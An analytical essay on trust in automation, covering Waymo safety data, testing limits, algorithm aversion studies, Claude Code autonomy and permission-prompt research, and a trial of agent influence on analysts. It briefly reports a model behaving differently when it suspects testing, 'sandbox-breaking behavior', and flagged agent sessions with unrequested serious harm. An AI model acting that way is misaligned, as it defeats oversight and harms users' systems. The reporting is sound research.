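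For injuries, the distance is ample. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes with a reported injury over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had about 180, or 82 per cent fewer. The difference varies with the kind of crash:

| Crashes with a reported injury, to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
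| Front to rear | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Secondary crashes | 55 | 23 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

The improvement is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, which include those where another driver hits a Waymo car from behind. The counts cover crashes regardless of fault, and the software can do less about how other people drive. Among crashes serious enough to set off an airbag, Waymo cars had 9 head-on collisions where human drivers would have had 13, a difference that could be due to chance.

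The cars had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected. A system that averaged eight or nine such crashes over this distance could have only 3 by luck, but luck could not explain the gap between 3 and 58. The evidence that the cars cause fewer serious injuries is therefore strong, even though the count is small.

All these figures come from Waymo, but outsiders have examined the method and the crashes. Waymo's analysis of its first 56.7 million miles appeared in a peer-reviewed journal (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*). It found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent), and no type of crash was significantly more common. An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, described in *Credibility-Weighted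 Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of the latest cars.

The most independent check is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers used crash reports that companies had filed with the US government from 2021 to 2024, and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, the reduction in all police-reportable crashes was only 35 per cent, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's cars had 4 per cent more than human drivers.

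Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. IIHS's figure for the city differs, probably in part because it includes crashes without injuries. Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and busy areas have more crashes. The studies all show a benefit, though people can reasonably disagree about its size.

Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody else can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crashes for every company that files reports, but a company's cars could have a reassuring mix and still crash too often. People who would trust one company's robotaxi because of another's record are relying on evidence about a different system, as Boeing did with its earlier flight-control software.

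Someone deciding whether to take a Waymo also needs to compare the car with the person who would otherwise drive. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it would like to compare its cars with alert, sober drivers, but nobody records how many miles those drivers cover. If they had half as many serious crashes as the average driver, they would still have had 29, compared with 3 for Waymo's cars. Most careful drivers therefore have little reason to refuse a ride on these grounds.

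Kalra and Paddock were right that this evidence would not exist before the cars went into service. Waymo uses a safety case, a kind of assurance case, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and afterwards checks that decision against its crash record. The first passengers had only the safety case to go on, as did pedestrians who had not agreed to take part. Defenders of proof can say that the company limited the cars to conditions it had examined. Those who favour extending trust can answer that the record exists only because people rode in the cars before there was one.

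### Tasks with frequent results

How precisely testers can estimate the rate of a rare failure depends more on the number of failures they see than on the number of trials. To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, they must see about 96 failures, whatever the rate is. Kalra and Paddock's second row is based on this result. It takes 8.8 billion miles of driving to see 96 deaths. If one woman in 200 who attends breast screening has cancer, a hospital needs to screen only about 19,000 women to see 96 cancers.

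A Swedish trial screened about 106,000 women for breast cancer. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, reported that radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8 per cent. The AI group had no more false alarms. According to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial, an earlier analysis found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. In terms of the delegation rule, AI raised the chance of being right and saved effort.

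The trial also avoided the dispute over benchmarks. Women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI support, so the two groups should have been alike in everything else, and there was no need to adjust for neighbourhoods or unreported cases. The trial tested radiologists working with the AI, so its result applies to the team, and a hospital that let the AI read scans alone could not rely on that result.

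Even so, the trial did not establish whether using AI reduces the number of cancers that come to light between screenings. These cancers matter because they include the ones that screening missed. They were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but a difference of that size could have arisen by chance. They are rarer than cancers found at screening, so confirming a 12 per cent reduction would take a very large trial.

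Weather forecasters learn even faster, since they can check a five-day forecast against the storm within five days. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model forecasts three days ahead about as well, on average, as earlier models did two days ahead. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September in the 2026 season, the model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 per cent at five days. It predicted storms' strength about as well as the official forecasts did.

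Forecasters can also score a prediction that nobody acted on. People could keep using the official forecast while the model built up a record, so testing it put no one in danger. A driverless car is harder to test this way, because what it does changes what other drivers do next. The forecasting record contains fewer independent trials than it appears to, since 20 forecasts of one hurricane may all be good or bad for the same reason. But each season brings new storms to test the model on, so people who doubt it can wait for more evidence.

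### When a good record misleads

All these calculations assume that the machine will stay the same and its future tasks will resemble those in the test. Suppose a delivery robot completes 3,000 trips without a failure, 30 of them in snow. The rule of three puts its overall failure rate below one in 1,000, but for trips in snow the upper limit is about one in ten. If the company moves the robot to a town where it snows on half of all days, the evidence no longer excludes a failure rate of 5 per cent, 50 times the original limit.

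Waymo's comparison covers city streets in places with little snow and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles to compare. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that the cars use only roads the company has already mapped. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could use a program's record in one environment to predict its reliability in another. War is an extreme case because an enemy looks for situations in which a weapon fails.

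An average can also hide who bears the risk. Phil Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that a low overall failure rate is not enough if the technology shifts danger from one group to another or drives negligently in particular situations. In Waymo's figures, injury crashes fell for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as well as for people in cars, which answers part of this concern. But a fault that appears only beside school buses, for example, could still go unnoticed in the total.

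Software updates also limit what testing can establish, because a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. A strict tester would therefore start counting miles again after every change. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software. A version that stayed on the road for three months at 4 million miles a week would cover about 52 million miles, which is plenty for comparing injury crashes but far too little for comparing deaths. The longer record is still useful if the versions are alike, but someone has to judge how alike they are. Updates also don't always work as intended. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, notes that some of the cars' faults persisted after a software fix.

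Testing many copies of a machine at once saves time only if they face different situations. Testing a hundred robots in one town through a mild winter doesn't show how they would handle a harsh one. A failure rate also doesn't show whether copies will fail at different times or all at once. If 1,000 copies each do one task a day and fail once in 1,000 tasks on average, one may fail each day, or all of them may fail together about once every three years. A hospital could cope with one broken robot a day, but perhaps not with 1,000 at once. If the robots do fail together, two years of tests might well show no failures.

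Finally, test results are a poor guide to real use if a system behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that this made the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

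## Evidence that people hold back from machines that work

A good test record helps a team only if people act on it, and the bottleneck claim is that they often don't. Low use is easy to measure, but it is harder to show that the machine would have done the job well, and harder still to show that people rejected it because they distrusted it.

### How much freedom people give AI agents

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic timed each turn from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn hardly changed, at about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January.

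The figure grew smoothly across model releases. If better models had been the only cause, it should have jumped at each release. Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. As evidence, it reports that between August and December the agent's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times staff stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 per cent success rate.

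A simpler explanation for the staff figures is that the agent improved and left people less to correct. METR's figure measures how long a person would need to do a task, not how long the model runs, so Anthropic warns against comparing it directly with the length of a turn. Few people should leave an agent alone if it fails half the time. Under the delegation rule, someone who gets a job right 99 per cent of the time should hand it to such an agent unchecked only if the effort saved is worth nearly half as much as avoiding an error.

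People gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns, against 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. According to Anthropic, newcomers approve each action in advance and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

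Anthropic interprets these figures as a steady accumulation of trust, but they could have other causes. Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the settings, and some people may just have taken a while to change them. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. Anthropic counted only accounts opened after 19 September and published its results in mid-February, so these users must have started about five sessions a day.

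The rate of automatic approval could double without any user changing their mind, if those who don't approve automatically are more likely to stop using the agent. Suppose 20 of every 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If 80 per cent of the automatic approvers keep using the agent but only 30 per cent of the others do, 16 automatic approvers and 24 others remain, and the rate rises from 20 to 40 per cent.

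A small group of enthusiasts could likewise account for the longest turns. These turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users had doubled and partly because people had returned from holiday to more tightly defined work. If new users and projects could shorten the turns, they could also have lengthened them in the autumn.

Many turns end for reasons that have little to do with distrust. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, in 32 per cent of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, so it partly limited its own autonomy.

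A deployment overhang is a plausible interpretation of this evidence. But Anthropic, which earns money when people use its agent, did not test whether the users who stopped or checked the agent would have been better off leaving it alone.

### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five laboratory studies, with 2,367 participants, that used tasks on which a machine did better than people and paid participants according to the result. In one study, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how real MBA students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true results, made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions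 or their own on ten more students, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

The model predicted better than people in every study. People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in predictions about MBA students, and 90 to 97 per cent larger when ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Among those who saw both the model's predictions and a human's, 83 per cent saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform, although in one of the four studies with this comparison the difference could have been due to chance. In the admissions study, betting on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own predictions.

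Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and attribute it to a double standard about mistakes. Seeing the model perform lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies that varied this, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one. Part of the fall in confidence was a sensible correction, though. In the largest study, people estimated how many of the 50 states the model would rank exactly right, and how many they would get right themselves:

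| States ranked exactly right, out of 50 | Model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by people who had seen neither perform | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Expected by people who had seen both perform | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Actual | 6.0 | 2.2 |

People who had seen the model perform still overestimated it and expected it to beat them, but fewer of them bet on it than people who had not. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55 per cent of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63 per cent of those who had not. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. Some participants correctly judged the model to be the better forecaster but still chose the human, so better information about its accuracy might not have changed their choice.

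Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite tendency. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, but some people read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Logg and colleagues then calculated how much weight each person gave it:

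**weight on advice = (second guess − first guess)/(advice − first guess).**

If the advice is 163 pounds, someone who guesses 143 and then changes to 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards it, a weight of 0.45. That was the average weight people gave to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. The average was 0.30 when the label said the advice came from a person, which would move the same guess only to 149 pounds.

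People also preferred algorithms for forecasts about pop songs and romantic attraction. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88 per cent of people chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66 per cent chose it over their own. Logg's team also asked 119 researchers to predict the result on romantic attraction, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

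The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's participants who had seen no mistakes preferred the model or were about evenly split. Logg's participants still used algorithms too little. They gave a weight of only 0.34 to advice from an algorithm that they knew drew on 314 people's guesses, although they would have done best to abandon their own guesses. Experts were more resistant. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than lay people's when both groups received the same advice from an algorithm.

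These experiments used simple statistical methods and predate today's AI systems. Wider reviews find that people's preferences depend on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people prefer AI for sales forecasting. They are reluctant to let it diagnose skin cancer, even though it does so at least as well as humans, because they want a diagnosis to take account of them personally.

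Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, reviewed two decades of experiments on consumers and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. This effect is small, meaning that one randomly chosen person's rating of a human would be higher than another's rating of an AI about 56 per cent of the time. Aversion was close to zero in the most recent years, and effects were smaller in more realistic studies, so the older laboratory results probably exaggerate how much people hold back today. The reviews disagree about robots, which drew the most negative responses in Zehnle and colleagues' data but the strongest appreciation in the other review.

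Zehnle and colleagues found more resistance in transport than in areas such as business and management. If that resistance extends to driverless taxis, it could lead to more injuries, because Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But someone who tells a pollster that she distrusts self-driving cars may be thinking of companies without a public record like Waymo's. Her answer is evidence of undertrust only if she would also refuse a ride in a car with a good safety record.

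### What soldiers say about drones and AI

Macdonald and Schneider (2018) observed in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* that debate about drones often focuses on their capabilities. Their 2017 article in *Foreign Affairs* drew on interviews and surveys of hundreds of US military personnel who call in and coordinate air strikes, according to the U.S. Naval War College's *Spotlight on Professor Jacquelyn Schneider*. The lives of these personnel may depend on the aircraft, and in scenarios with a high risk to both aircrew and ground troops, 63 per cent preferred a crewed one.

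Human pilots flew these drones remotely, so the troops were choosing between a pilot in the cockpit and a pilot at a screen. Their answers are weak evidence about trust in machines that make their own decisions. The troops may also have had good reason for their choice. The think tank CNAS (2018) pointed out in a reply that drone pilots had a detailed but narrow "soda straw" view of the battlefield, without the wider view that helps someone in a cockpit make sense of events. Better drones could solve that problem without any change in attitudes.

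A critique in War on the Rocks added that the people surveyed had almost certainly never been in the high-risk scenario. Another reply there argued that the survey might already be out of date. During the fight for the Syrian city of Raqqa, demand for drones was endless even though other aircraft were available, which suggested that troops had come to prefer them.

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College asked about AI more directly in a survey described for the Modern War Institute. In October 2023, nearly 100 senior officers at two US war colleges each read nine randomly varied descriptions of an AI-enhanced military system in a war with a comparably powerful enemy. They rated their trust in working with each system from 1 to 5. Officers trusted a system more when it was precise, nonlethal, supervised by people and used in compliance with international law. They also gave weight to civilian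 casualties, the protection of their own forces and the success of the mission. A lack of oversight lowered their trust even when the description mentioned that rivals such as China or Russia were adopting the technology.

Lushenko put the same questions to nearly 500 officer cadets in November 2023. The cadets were more trusting than the first group and more willing to work with inaccurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. Neither group was a representative sample, and both rated hypothetical systems.

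The officers' answers look more like judgement than aversion, because their trust rose with precision. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 per cent from any strike system that left no human to hold accountable. Some of their other concerns were about whether an army should use such a weapon at all. Rejecting an accurate weapon because its use would be unlawful does not mean trusting it too little.

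### Other reasons for low use

People may hold back because a machine is worse than its supporters believe. Browne, Harp and colleagues, four US Air Force officers, made this argument about autonomous combat aircraft in *Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025). In a well-known trial, an AI system had beaten an experienced F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights, but the system received perfect information about the enemy's position, speed and direction, which the pilot lacked. Real pilots have to work out where everyone is from displays that may show friends as enemies or show aircraft that aren't there. Browne and colleagues add that nobody can collect the right training data before a war starts, and that even crude deception can defeat AI systems.

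They also used driverless cars as a warning, writing that companies such as Waymo had yet to deploy fully autonomous vehicles successfully. Waymo's record since then has undermined that comparison. Their point about deception has held up better, since other drivers do not normally try to make a Waymo crash. If they are right about combat aircraft, the Air Force trusts autonomy too much rather than too little, because its budget plans showed spending on autonomous aircraft rising steeply from 2026 to 2029.

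Organisations may also be slow to use a machine that all their staff trust. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative but argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how quickly its effects appear. An insurer might be convinced that an AI system assesses claims well and still need two years to clean up its records, retrain its staff and rewrite its contracts. A survey in the first year would find very little use of the system, and more trust would not speed up the work on the records.

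Liability can keep use low even when people know exactly how reliable a machine is. Suppose a manager pays an extra penalty *x* if an error comes from the machine, perhaps because a court or an employer would forgive a human mistake more readily. Delegation is then worthwhile for the manager only when

**(1 − *p*)(*L* + *x*) < (1 − *h*)*L* + *s*.**

In the earlier example, a penalty as large as the loss raises the threshold from 0.97 to 0.985. The manager will then turn down a machine with *p* = 0.98 even without underestimating it.

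People may also hold back because they want to do a task themselves. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults how much of a task they wanted an AI agent to do for them. Each person judged nine of 45 tasks. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), the average was 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. People wanted the agent to do less when they worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling.

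In this survey, each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with a 0.47-point stronger wish to delegate, while each extra point of worry about fulfilment was associated with a wish only 0.08 points weaker. This is some of the better evidence for the bottleneck claim, but people rated their trust and their wish to delegate in the same sitting, so the two ratings may partly reflect one attitude, and nobody handed over a real task. The participants also viewed AI more favourably than most people do, with 62 per cent reporting a positive or very positive view.

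Wheeler and colleagues conclude that many people want an agent to do much of the work while they keep the final say. One participant wanted the agent to act on its own but get approval for major changes. However, people explicitly asked for review, approval or control in only 8.8 per cent of the written answers. In two-thirds, they asked for help or guidance, which could mean they wanted to stay in charge or just to take part.

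A study by Shao and colleagues covered 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary. The workers may have distrusted AI, enjoyed the work, feared for their jobs or known something the experts did not.

### Telling low trust from other causes

These explanations lead to different predictions about what would increase use:

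| Cause of low use | What should increase use |
|---|---|
| People underrate the machine | Good evidence of its reliability, with nothing else changed |
| The machine is worse than claimed | A better machine |
| The organisation changes slowly | Time, training and new procedures |
| Liability | Having someone else bear the cost of the machine's errors |
| People want to keep the task | Letting them keep the parts they value |

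The most useful data would come from tasks that people kept for themselves. A hospital could run an AI system silently on scans that radiologists read alone, and later compare both sets of readings with what the patients turned out to have. If the system did no better, the radiologists lost nothing by working without it. If it did better, the hospital could show its record to half of the radiologists, chosen at random, and see whether they began to use it more. Separately, the hospital could offer to pay for any liability arising from the system's errors. If radiologists then used the system more without changing their estimates of its accuracy, that would suggest concern about liability had held them back.

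Software companies could do something similar with AI agents. A company could check whether interruptions were necessary by letting a copy of the agent finish a random sample of the interrupted tasks in a sealed environment, then testing the code. It could also randomly assign new users to different approval settings and follow them over time, including those who stopped using the agent. This would separate the effect of growing trust from the effects of default settings and of sceptical users leaving.

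Learning more about a machine can make people more willing to choose it. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed experiments that seemed to show that patients always prefer a human. Patients preferred the human only when the human and the AI had equally good records, and they clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had performed better. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people were about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many did not.

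People who change their minds after learning the machine's record may have been undertrusting it. Those who don't may have one of the other reasons for holding back, or may be like Dietvorst's participants who expected the model to do better than they would and still chose to rely on themselves. But a change of mind matters to the team only if the team's work improves. If the radiologists used the system more after seeing its record and still missed just as many cancers, distrust had not been causing the misses.

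## Evidence that people rely on machines too much or at the wrong times

People who have accepted a machine can also follow it when they shouldn't. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means giving a machine's output too much weight relative to other evidence. A doctor may treat a healthy patient because the software reported a tumour, or send a sick one home because it reported nothing.

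Expertise does not always prevent such mistakes. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks possible signs of cancer. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used the software. They may have assumed that unmarked areas were free of cancer, but six readers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

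### Approving dangerous commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how carefully people read Claude Code's requests for permission to act. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

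About 17 per cent of people who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The drop looks like fatigue, but those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. That figure alone is weak evidence, because if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, someone who read every prompt perfectly would approve 99.9 per cent of them. Comparing it with the test results is more informative. People who never read the prompts would refuse dangerous commands no more often than harmless ones. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, while ordinary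 users refuse about 3 per cent of all prompts, so some testers were evidently reading. After 50 prompts, the testers refused dangerous commands at a rate close to the ordinary users' 3 per cent.

According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have also turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about certain kinds of command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

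The test probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about, and the vendor paid them to get through a task. A developer whose own database is at stake has more reason to read the prompts. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated check.

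Anthropic re-examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Where people had approved actions themselves, 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting data from a live database. People do sometimes fail to stop serious harm, but the percentage is a poor guide to ordinary sessions because Anthropic looked only at suspicious ones and had an AI model grade them.

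Willison (2026), an outside commentator, agrees in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions during high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice can fit with this view, because someone who reviews five commands and expects one of them to be risky is in a better position than someone on the sixtieth routine prompt. Under the rule for checking, a review that catches 5 per cent of dangerous commands is worth making only if it costs less than a twentieth of the average loss they would cause.

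### Analysts who took the agent's side

A person who reads a dangerous command can see that it is a mistake, but much professional work consists of choices with no single right answer. People might be expected to rely on their own judgement in such choices. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026, tested whether they do.

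Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to estimate how much an advice service had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend the service or end it, and would extend it if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent. To produce an estimate, each analyst had to make four choices:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost |
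| How to compare farms | Changes before and after joining, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustments |
| Which farms to assess | Those that joined, or the whole membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally, or larger producers more |

Each decision had two defensible options, and a separate coin flip for each analyst and decision determined which one the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option, but the researchers had told it to switch if the data clearly supported the other. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

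The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the agent had no influence. They chose the other option 14 per cent of the time, so the coin changed the chance of their choosing a given option by 72 percentage points (86 − 14). In roughly 72 decisions out of 100, the analyst would have chosen differently if the coin had landed the other way.

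KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77 per cent of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts probably had no view yet, since they knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, so some of their deference to the agent is unsurprising. More strikingly, when an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60 per cent of the time, compared with only about 7 per cent when the agent agreed. Analysts rarely spoke first, so the 60 per cent probably rests on a few dozen decisions at most.

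The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. But someone who knew only which options the agent had favoured could predict 82 per cent of the analysts' recommendations to extend or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it needs confirmation. An obvious explanation is that each of the four choices could shift the estimated benefit by several percentage points, while the board's threshold was only 3 to 4 per cent.

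Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent at all. They may have been hiding its role, or they may have found its arguments convincing and adopted them. Turner (2026) points out in *AI advice and expert judgment* that, either way, asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. People's accounts of other influences are also unreliable. In an experiment described in The Transmitter, estate agents denied that a manipulated asking price had affected their valuations, although it affected them as much as it did students.

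None of this shows that the analysts made mistakes. An analyst who has two defensible options and no strong reason to prefer one loses little by taking the agent's. But this harms people who treat the analyst's signature as evidence of a second opinion, and the harm grows when many analysts use the same agent. When the researchers did not tell the agent to favour any option, it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. A government that commissioned ten separate analyses might therefore receive ten matching reports and take their agreement as confirmation, when much of it came from the tendencies of one model.

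The trial probably overstates how strongly an agent pushes in ordinary work, because the researchers told this one to argue for a side. It also used a single task with invented data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. An effect of 72 points is too large to dismiss on those grounds, but it might be much smaller for analysts who know the subject well and have their own reputations at stake.

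### Whether people and AI do better together

If people followed machines only when the machines were right, a person and a machine together should do at least as well as whichever is better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by combining 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

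Combinations of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large improvement. But they did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), according to the abstract on The Living Library. Adding AI therefore usually helped the person, though leaving the task to the better of the two would often have produced better results.

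A simple example shows how both results can be true. Suppose an AI system reads 90 scans out of 100 correctly and a doctor reads 70 correctly. She accepts the system's answer on 80 scans and uses her own on the other 20. If she picks those 20 at random, the team gets 72 + 14, or 86, right, which is 16 more than the doctor alone and 4 fewer than the system alone. Now suppose her 20 scans include all ten that the system gets wrong. If she still reads 70 per cent of the 20 correctly, the team gets 80 + 14, or 94, right, which is more than either alone. She relies on the system equally often in both cases, but at better times in the second.

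Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Such losses would be expected if people overrode the AI too often or in the wrong cases. The average loss therefore does not show that people relied on AI too much, and part of this evidence supports the claim that people trust machines too little.

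Teams also lost on decision-making tasks, while MIT Sloan lists creating content, especially with generative AI, among the tasks where human-machine combinations are most likely to succeed. Perhaps a person and a machine can each write the parts of a document they are good at, but when their diagnoses differ, only one can be used.

The comparison is also demanding. A hospital has to decide in advance whether to rely on the doctor, the system or both, while Vaccaro and colleagues could see afterwards which had done better. The Swedish mammography trial instead tested whether screening was better with AI than without it, which was the practical question for its hospitals.

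All the experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, before today's AI agents, and most gave people little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which reanalyses the same data, counts only 10 of 74 studies in which people found out whether their answers were right. None of them compared people with and without this feedback. A doctor who never learns which scans the system misread cannot work out when to override it. Some of the loss may therefore come from how researchers set up the experiments. People who work with a system for months and see the results could do better, but those who see the results only years later, or never, could do worse.

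### Emergencies and war

In an emergency, people have little time to question a machine, and a mistake can do serious harm. In an experiment reported in 2016 by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a robot guided people through a building before the researchers released artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants then followed the robot, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. In a further test, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

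Participants may have suspected that the emergency was staged, and a robot that has just taken a wrong turn might still be able to find the fire exits. But the experiment shows that people do not always abandon a machine after seeing it fail. Dietvorst's participants abandoned the machine more often, and they had their own forecasts to use instead.

The Patriot missile system had the same kind of failure twice in the 2003 Iraq war. Ten days before a Patriot battery shot down the US Navy F/A-18, another mistook a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait for a missile that homes in on radar. The crew fired and killed both airmen. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

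That training suited the heavy missile attack the designers had planned for, in which a crew that hesitates may die. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system had misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000, it would have flagged about four friendly aircraft as threats. With so many friendly flights and so few missiles, an alert deserved much less trust than it would have in the attack the designers expected.

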